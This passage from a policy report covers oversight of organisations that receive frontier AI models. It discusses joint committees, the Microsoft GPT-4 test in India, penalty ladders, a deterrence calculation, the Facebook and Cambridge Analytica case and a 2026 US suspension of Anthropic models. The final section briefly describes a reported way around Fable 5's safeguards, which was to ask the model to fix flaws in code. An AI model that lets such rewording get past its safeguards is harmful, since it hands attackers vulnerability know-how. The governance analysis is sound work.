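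A member of an AI committee could misuse a list of unpatched flaws in much the same way. The access agreement could include a similar rule.

> A member shall declare a conflict and leave before the discussion begins if they own shares in the other company, have worked for it in the past two years, are seeking work there, or if their own conduct is under discussion. Outside members shall not have a financial interest in either company. The Secretary shall check every declaration against public records once a year.

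The Global Fund's rules allow each group on a committee only one member with a conflict of interest, so that the group can still vote when that person withdraws. In 46% of the committees, at least one group had more than two such members. An AI committee with three members each from the provider and the recipient could easily adopt the same rule.

Members also need time. The Global Fund's committee members are volunteers, often with full-time jobs, and the 2016 auditors listed lack of time as a possible cause of weak oversight. The fund later paid for oversight officers, who analyse data and help members plan oversight. Committees that had an officer considered the post key to their work, according to the Global Fund (2023). But three of the four pilot countries the auditors sampled did not keep the post after the pilot because money was short. Aidspan, which reports on the fund, concluded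 that lasting improvement needs a costed and properly resourced plan.

An AI committee should have a secretary from the start, paid from the shared audit fund and not by either company. Some evidence suggests that such support works. One study found that 79% of poorly rated Global Fund grants improved after their committees got help with oversight. But the project that provided the help also produced the study, and poorly rated grants have plenty of room to improve.

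### What the committee reads

The secretary should send out the papers ten working days before each meeting. The papers should include the recipient's quarterly report, the provider's count of alerts, a list of unresolved audit findings, and any changes either side plans to make. The provider has to contribute too, because the recipient can't otherwise know that a new model version is coming or that the provider has loosened a safeguard.

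The 2023 audit found that the Global Fund's committees still needed better and more timely data. A separate audit of the fund's grant monitoring (Global Fund, 2024) warned that fragmented reporting tools could cause delays and reporting fatigue. An AI committee should therefore use the reports that the contract already requires instead of inventing its own forms. It also shouldn't duplicate the auditor's work. Many of the fund's committee members believed they were supposed to provide assurance, and carried out extensive site visits that their guidelines did not call for.

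Committee papers shouldn't contain transcripts or details of unpatched flaws, since counts and case numbers are enough for most decisions. If an alert concerns the recipient's own managers, the provider should first take it to the outside members and the auditor, because putting it in the papers would warn those managers.

Quarterly meetings are slow. If the committee meets on 15 May to discuss the report on January to March, an event from 1 January will be more than 19 weeks old. The secretary should therefore be able to call an emergency meeting within two working days of an incident notice.

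### Who decides, and who has the last word

A committee that only advises can discuss problems freely, but the provider or recipient can ignore it. If the committee decides everything, it could slow down urgent work, and each company could block whatever it disliked. The contract can avoid both problems by setting the committee's authority separately for each kind of decision.

| Matter | Committee's role | Last word if the companies disagree |
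|---|---|---|
| A new use, tool or group of users | Decides | Provider |
| How and when to correct an audit finding | Decides | Outside members |
| How the recipient organises its alert reviewers | Advises | Recipient, within the contract's minimum standards |
| Whether an event was a breach | Advises | An independent arbitrator |
| Emergency suspension | Hears about it afterwards | Provider |
| Changes to the reporting duties | Advises | Nobody; both companies must sign |

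The recipient would have good reason to object if the provider could decide what counted as a breach, because the provider could then end an unprofitable contract over a minor mistake. But the provider needs to be able to suspend access in an emergency without waiting for an arbitrator.

The contract also has to specify what happens while the two sides disagree. If the recipient can continue a disputed use in the meantime, it benefits from delaying a decision.

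> If the Committee does not agree on a matter within ten working days, either company may refer it to the executives named in Schedule G, who have five working days to agree. If they do not agree, the person or company named in Schedule H shall decide within a further five working days. Until the matter is resolved, the Recipient shall not begin a disputed new use. Nobody may use this clause to weaken the duties on incidents, records and audits, or to delay an emergency suspension.

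A dispute could then last at most 20 working days. That may still be too long if a client needs a flaw fixed immediately, so the outside members could have the power to approve temporary use with extra logging.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee years before Glasswing or Daybreak. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors, uses OpenAI's models in products such as the Bing search engine. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the companies set up the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They defined capability thresholds above which the board would review a model before its first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft wrote that they had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

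The board became a subject of public dispute in June 2024, when the *New York Times* reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance division. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

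Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that Microsoft had first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the allegation was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

Microsoft then changed its account. In August 2024, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. They asked which capability threshold triggered a board review, how the board reached decisions, who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto.

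OpenAI said little publicly about the test at the time, and its statement to the *New York Times* defended its safety record in general terms. In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. One of OpenAI's directors reportedly heard about it informally after a board meeting.

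Microsoft admitted that the test had used an early GPT-4, but how the safety board responded is still unclear. Kokotajlo claimed that the board did nothing, though his account is partly second-hand. His claim is compatible with the later report that OpenAI had objected, since a company can object beforehand and not pursue the matter afterwards. Microsoft's accounts of the GPT-4 review also differ. Its 2023 document credits the joint board, while Shaw credited a predecessor, but the board may have taken its name later.

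The rule that Microsoft described covered a "first release", which could have been read to exclude a limited test in one country. An access agreement should require a review before anyone outside the two companies uses a new model, however small the test. It should also require technical controls that block use until the committee approves. With hosted access, the provider can keep a new model switched off for the recipient's accounts until the secretary has recorded the committee's approval.

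### Minutes, boards and regulators

Dated minutes could have settled whether the safety board had approved the Indian test before it began. Minutes should record who attended, which papers they had, who withdrew, and each decision with a name and date. If a member disagreed, the minutes should give the reason in that member's own words. Company lawyers will probably want shorter minutes, because a court might order the companies to hand them over. A fixed list of required entries makes it harder to leave things out.

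The minutes should go to each company's board without passing through the managers they discuss. OpenAI adopted a similar principle for its internal reviews in December 2023. ETV Bharat reported that a Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to the company's leadership and board at the same time, and that the board could reverse the leadership's decisions.

This doesn't help when both companies are content to leave a problem unaddressed, so the outside members need a way to contact a public authority without either company's permission.

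> The Secretary shall send the minutes to both boards of directors on the same day, within five working days of the meeting. If a finding that the auditor has marked as serious remains open 60 days after its due date, the outside members shall report it to the Authority. Neither company may prevent or delay the report.

Without the automatic deadline, outside members may be reluctant to report people they meet every quarter. The deadline also means that the authority gets only the few cases the committee has failed to resolve.

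### Banks that designed the rules

Large US banks helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), an association whose members include their security chiefs. According to Anthropic, eight ARC members helped define who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look at a conversation.

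The banks were well placed to help, since they know which rules govern their clients' data. Wells Fargo said that the system gave it "exactly what we asked for". However, although the banks and Anthropic designed the system together, Anthropic's announcement describes no standing body in which they would jointly review alerts. The contributors Anthropic lists are customers and cloud companies, and none of them represents the people a misused model might harm.

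Customers objected mainly to Anthropic's staff reading their conversations, so they might accept a committee that saw the number of alerts and how each case ended, but no transcripts.

ARC, or a similar association, could host one committee for a whole industry, which would spare the provider dozens of separate meetings. In the earlier example, eight banks that pooled their experience would see a real alert about every two years instead of every 17, so their reviewers would have cases to learn from. Because the banks compete with one another, the committee would have to discuss only alerts and repairs, not business plans. The banks also share an interest in keeping their duties light, so the committee would need outside members even more than one with a single recipient.

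### A quarterly agenda

A two-hour meeting for a security firm and its provider might look like this.

| Item | Minutes | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest, and who must withdraw | 5 | Secretary |
| Actions from the last meeting, overdue ones first | 15 | Secretary |
| Incidents and near misses, and how the firm searched for others | 25 | Recipient |
| Alerts: the provider's count against the firm's, and results of staged attacks | 20 | Provider |
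| Planned changes to models, tools, safeguards and uses | 20 | Both companies |
| New onward users, and complaints from existing ones | 10 | Recipient |
| Audit findings, including disputed ones | 15 | Auditor |
| Private session without either company | 10 | Outside members and auditor |

Overdue actions come near the start of the meeting because a committee that leaves them until the end often runs out of time. In the private session, the auditor can say things that would be awkward to say in front of a company, such as that managers sat in on every staff interview.

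A committee can follow this agenda every quarter and still achieve nothing. Counting meetings won't reveal this, yet the 2016 audit found that the number of meetings held was the Global Fund's most common measure of how well committees coordinated. Better warning signs include the following.

- The executives have stopped coming, and their replacements can't decide anything.
- Papers arrive the day before the meeting, or members first see them in the room.
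- The minutes say that the committee "noted" reports, but give no decisions, names or dates.
- The same audit finding appears at three meetings in a row, each time with a later deadline.
- Nobody has ever withdrawn because of a conflict of interest.
- Members learn of incidents from the press or from customers, as the Deployment Safety Board reportedly learned of the test in India.
- The committee has never refused or delayed anything.

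A committee that approves every request without delay may not be checking them. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. But a recipient that knows the rules well may only ask for things the committee should approve. The outside members can find out by arranging for one senior person at the recipient to submit a request with an obvious fault, such as a plan to test a hospital's network without the hospital's written permission. If the committee approves it, the members aren't reading their papers.

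## Acting on a breach: penalties, suspension and cut-off

Reports, audits and committees have little effect if nothing happens when they uncover a breach. The contract should therefore list the possible responses. Otherwise the provider may have to choose between ignoring a breach and ending the relationship.

### A ladder of responses

The table lists eight responses, mildest first. The times are rough estimates.

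| Response | Evidence that should be enough | Model on the provider's servers | Model on a cloud platform | Copy on the recipient's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One unexplained alert, or a report that doesn't match other records | Same day | Same day | Same day, with few records to check the answer against |
| Corrective plan | A fault that an auditor or reviewer has confirmed | Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks, plus a visit to check the repair |
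| Closer monitoring | Several small faults, or one failed control | Hours | Days, if the platform must change its settings | Weeks, to send someone to the site |
| Reduced access | A confirmed serious fault in one team, use or tool | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Future versions only |
| Suspension | A credible sign that serious misuse is under way | Minutes | Minutes to days, depending on the platform | No technical means; a court order may take weeks |
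| Termination | Proof of a serious breach, or repeated failure to repair faults | Minutes after the decision | Hours to days after the decision | The licence ends, but the copy still works |
| Damages | Proof of the breach and of the loss it caused | Months or years | Months or years | Months or years |
| Referral to authorities | Reasonable suspicion of a crime or of danger to outsiders | Same day | Same day | Same day |

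The column for the provider's servers covers hosted fine-tuning and customers that keep their own logs, although the provider will usually take longer to gather evidence against those customers. If the weights are openly published, the provider can only question, sue or report the people it can identify.

The evidence needed for a suspension should depend on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. Suppose a week's suspension would cost a security firm and its clients $200,000, while a real attack left running for that week would do $10 million of damage. Suspension is then worthwhile on average if the chance that the attack is real is above 2%. In the earlier example of automated alerts, about one flag in a thousand was correct, and after a second program had dismissed most of the false flags, about 1.8% of the remaining flags were. Both figures are below 2%, so a flag should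 lead to an urgent query, and the suspension should wait until a person has read the transcript. If nobody outside the recipient can read it, the provider could suspend the account when the query has gone unanswered for, say, four hours.

Termination might cost the same firm $3 million, which would put the threshold at 30%. But the provider can wait for much stronger proof before terminating, because the suspension has already stopped the attack.

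> The Provider may suspend an account immediately if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the account is being used to cause serious harm. It must suspend no more accounts than necessary to stop the harm, give written reasons within one working day, and restore access after ten working days unless the arbitrator extends the suspension.

Penalties should also rise with the seriousness of the breach. If a late report and the sale of an unpatched flaw both end the contract, a recipient that has already missed a deadline faces no further penalty under the contract for selling a flaw. This is another reason why the contract's early triggers should lead only to a limited review.

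Nobody can recall a model's weights once a recipient has copied them. A court can order the recipient to delete its copy, but someone then has to establish that no other copy exists. A provider could encrypt the weights and issue a new key each month, though skilled engineers might copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs. The provider has most of its bargaining power before it hands over the weights, when it can still refuse or demand a large deposit.

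### When a breach pays

A recipient that could gain *G* by breaking the contract has to weigh that against its possible losses. Let *p* be the chance that the overseer detects the breach, and *q* the chance that the provider acts on it. If the provider acts, the recipient pays damages *L* and loses continued access, which is worth *V*.

The recipient therefore loses *L* + *V* with probability *p* × *q*, so its average loss is *p* × *q* × (*L* + *V*). It keeps *G* in any case. On average, the breach earns it *G* − *p* × *q* × (*L* + *V*), which is zero or less if

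*p* × *q* × (*L* + *V*) ≥ *G*.

This assumes that the recipient cares only about money and treats a 10% chance of losing $10 million as the same as losing $1 million. Many companies are more cautious than that, and most have other reasons to behave well, but the condition matters for those without such reasons.

Suppose a security firm pays $500,000 a year for a cyber model and expects to earn $3 million from continued access. It could make $2 million by secretly selling flaws it finds in clients' systems, causing $20 million of damage. The overseer has a 30% chance of noticing, and if the overseer notices, the provider has a 50% chance of acting. The first row of the table assumes that the firm must pay for all the damage. In the other rows, the contract caps its liability at a year's fees.

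| Case | *p* | *q* | *L* ($m) | *V* ($m) | Average loss ($m) | Does a $2m breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 3.45 | No |
| Capped damages | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Capped, and the overseer detects everything | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 | Yes |
| Capped, and the provider always acts | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Capped, with certain detection and action | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.50 | No |
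| The same, but a rival sells a similar model | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | Yes |

The damages are the first part of the deterrent to fail, because the cap cuts them by 97.5% as soon as both sides sign. With the cap in place, even perfect monitoring would not deter the breach unless the provider also became more likely to act. If detection and action were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 76%. At the original probabilities of detection and action, the cap would have to be at least $10.3 million, or more than twenty years' fees, to deter the breach.

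Removing the cap may not be enough either. Contract damages normally compensate the provider for its own losses, and in this example most of the harm falls on the firm's clients. The contract could fix the damages in advance, but US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that works as a punishment. The contract could also let injured outsiders sue the recipient directly. A small firm might be unable to pay $10 million whatever the contract says, so the provider might ask for a deposit or a bank guarantee.

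The same calculation limits how harshly a provider can treat a recipient that reports its own breach. With the cap, a firm that hides its breach loses about $525,000 on average. If reporting the breach leads to certain termination and damages, costing the firm $3.5 million, it will keep quiet.

The condition also applies to the firm rather than its staff. An employee who sells a flaw for $50,000 doesn't bear the firm's loss of access and has more to fear from dismissal or prosecution. Referral to the police therefore matters most when the wrongdoer is an individual.

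### Customers too valuable to punish

A provider may be least likely to act against its largest customers. A customer that pays $40 million a year brings in about $3.3 million a month and may move to a rival if suspended. If the misuse harmed only third parties, the provider may lose nothing by not acting, and acting could reveal that it vetted the customer badly. Large customers are also better able to negotiate a low cap on damages.

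A contract can make it harder for the provider to ignore a breach. For breaches that are easy to verify, such as a report 30 days late, the customer's access could shrink automatically unless a named executive signs a waiver giving reasons. The waiver would go to the committee's outside members. The provider's own auditor could list the year's breaches and compare the penalties for the ten largest customers with those for everyone else.

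If the provider doesn't act, others could. A cloud platform can cut off a customer under its own terms, though it also earns money from that customer. The shared body that assigns auditors could withdraw a certificate that every provider requires. This would strengthen deterrence, because the recipient would lose access to every provider's models. But competing providers that agree to refuse a customer could break competition law, so it would be safer for a public authority to run the scheme.

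Public authorities have powers of their own. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the powers the US government could use without a new law. It concludes that a full licensing regime would probably need legislation, but that officials were likely to make further use of export controls and agencies were reasonably likely to attach conditions to federal funding. An agency could, for example, require its contractors to report how they use AI models.

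Such measures can be slow. The government barred EcoHealth from federal funding more than five years after its missing report was due.

### How Facebook oversaw outside apps

Facebook's oversight of app developers is the best-documented case of a company overseeing outsiders to whom it had given something valuable. The developers built games, quizzes and other apps that could collect users' personal data from Facebook. Their position was much like that of organisations that receive a model. Facebook was the equivalent of the model provider, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was the public authority.

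In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. According to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Facebook had said that apps could see only the information they needed, when they could reach nearly all of a user's personal data. Facebook settled without a trial, and the resulting order became final in August 2012. It banned misleading claims about privacy and required Facebook to run a privacy programme, which an independent professional had to assess every two years.

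Facebook's platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook generally let developers onto the platform once they had ticked a box accepting its rules. A program checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook didn't check the policy's contents. An app could also collect data about its users' friends who had never installed it.

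An academic in the UK created one of these apps in November 2013. The *Complaint* (2019) from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes what happened next. In June 2014 the academic agreed to supply data to Cambridge Analytica, which wanted to target political advertising at voters by personality. A survey company paid about 270,000 people to install the app and take a personality test, and the app also reached tens of millions of their friends. By May 2015 the academic had passed on names, birthdays, locations, personality scores and page "likes" for about 30 million Americans, and had received £200,000 on top of the survey costs, in a sale that Facebook's rules prohibited.

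Facebook learned of the data transfer from a story that *The Guardian* published on 11 December 2015. Within days, the academic and Cambridge Analytica confirmed that personality scores had been transferred. Facebook told them to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica said it had. In June 2016 the academic signed a certificate of deletion, in which he admitted selling the underlying data as well as the scores. Cambridge Analytica provided a similar certificate in April 2017, sixteen months after the article.

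Facebook had good reasons to doubt these assurances. Before the article appeared, its political advertising staff had asked for an investigation of Cambridge Analytica and called the firm "sketchy (to say the least)". The firm also advertised on Facebook, and in late 2016 some of the staff knew that it was naming its audiences there after personality traits. This was a reason to check whether it still had the data, though not proof that it did. Although more than 30 employees knew about the original breach, Facebook told reporters in March 2017 that its investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing.

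The matter became a scandal in March 2018, when reporters from the *New York Times* suggested that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data. Facebook's share price fell by almost 14% in a week. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy that year, so there was little chance of making it pay by the time the FTC announced separate action against it in 2019. The District of Columbia (2018) sued Facebook for, among other things, failing to make sure that the data had been deleted. Only 852 District residents had installed the app, but it had collected data on more than 340,000 others.

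### The clean report

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to carry out the required assessments, which gave no warning. PwC (2018) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough throughout the two years to 11 February 2017 to give reasonable assurance. The report became public in redacted form. The *Guardian* article and the academic's certificate both date from those two years.

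PwC based its opinion on Facebook managers' description of the privacy programme and did not examine whether Facebook had complied with privacy law. It reached the same verdict in all three of its assessments, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The first assessment included a caveat about makers of phones and other devices, who also had access to users' data, so the FTC had at least one warning.

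PwC may also not have known how Facebook decided on penalties. The US Department of Justice alleges that the severity and speed of Facebook's response to developers who broke the rules depended partly on how much money they brought in, and that Facebook never told PwC this. Chopra cites internal documents according to which Facebook would let apps collect excessive data if they spent more than a certain amount on its advertising, and cut off apps that spent less. If the allegation is right, Facebook's largest customers were the least likely to be punished, and a certificate from an app that Facebook was unwilling to cut off would have given very little assurance.

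Facebook settled with the FTC in 2019 for $5 billion, neither admitting nor denying most of the allegations. It paid the SEC another $100 million for misleading investors. The FTC penalty equalled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Chopra, one of the FTC's five commissioners at the time, voted against the settlement and argued that "breaking the law has to be riskier than following it", which is the deterrence condition. He complained that the majority had cited no analysis of what Facebook had gained. Without an estimate of that gain, *G*, nobody could tell whether $5 billion was enough.

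The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) keeps self-certification but adds checks around it. These new rules are more useful to an overseer of AI recipients than the size of the fine.

- Every developer must certify once a year that it follows the rules, and state why it needs each type of data. If it doesn't, Facebook must cut off its access unless it puts this right within 30 days.
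- Facebook must test compliance itself, using manual reviews, automated scans and at least yearly audits or technical tests.
- Penalties must depend only on the severity of the violation, the developer's bad conduct or history, and the law. A developer's value to Facebook may no longer count.
- The FTC can approve or reject the assessor, whose findings may not rest mainly on what Facebook's managers say.
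- Facebook must report confirmed misuse affecting 500 or more users to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days.

The 30 days start only when Facebook has confirmed the misuse, which is the drafting mistake that the sample incident clause avoids.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, also has to certify every quarter that the company is complying with the privacy programme. According to the FTC (2019), a false certificate could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. These penalties would fall on him personally, and he couldn't pass them on to shareholders.

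### What a recipient's certificate is worth

The deletion certificates were of some use. In December 2015 the academic had admitted only to passing on personality scores. He disclosed the sale of the underlying data when a settlement required him to sign a formal statement. That statement contradicted what he and Cambridge Analytica had said six months earlier, which should have led to an inspection. Without one, Facebook had a more accurate account of the breach but no evidence that the data had been deleted.

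A provider should first compare a certificate with its own records. If a recipient certifies that it has stopped using a model for unapproved tests, the provider can look for such tests in the logs. The certificate should also list everyone who received the material, since the academic had supplied similar data to a second company. An auditor could then examine each recipient's file histories and backups.

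An auditor can't rule out a copy of the weights on an unlisted machine, so a certificate that all copies are gone mainly adds a penalty for lying. The penalty deters only a signatory who expects someone to check and has something to lose. Cambridge Analytica, for example, had little to lose after it filed for bankruptcy.

### The June 2026 suspension

A government order can end access to a hosted model within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US export control directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. It told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, while its other models stayed available.

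CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. It probably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

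Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known more than it shared. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that conversations with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the move. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud platform.

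Some of Anthropic's early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, observes that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept access. Nobody had accused ENISA of misusing anything. Its job is to help defend European networks, so cutting it off may have made some of them less safe.

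The shutdown lasted nineteen days, and customers had no published criteria for getting the models back. In an emergency, a government can reasonably suspend access before examining the evidence, because a short suspension is easy to reverse. By the earlier calculation, even a small chance of great harm can justify one. But the losses grow each day, and after a week the government should know more about the danger than it did at the start. De Mooy proposes that a government review of a model should end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release with conditions or a delay of fixed length. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. Recipients facing suspension should have similar rights, which are easier to add to a contract than to pass into law.

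Although this was not a response to a breach by a recipient, it shows that a provider that wants to respond in a measured way must be able to sort its users before an emergency, by organisation, team, purpose and, where the law requires it, nationality. Otherwise it can only cut off everyone or no one, and it will usually hesitate to cut off everyone over one customer's breach. The roughly 200 organisations with Mythos Preview were already on a list, which probably made it easier to keep some of them connected.

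Blunt suspensions can also weaken later threats. A bank that lost Fable 5 without warning has good reason to sign up with a second provider. That is sensible, and a hospital should do the same, but access to Anthropic's models is then worth less to the customer, so the threat of losing it deters less. In the example above, the value of the security firm's access fell from $3 million to $500,000 once a rival sold a similar model, and the breach became profitable even though detection and punishment were certain.
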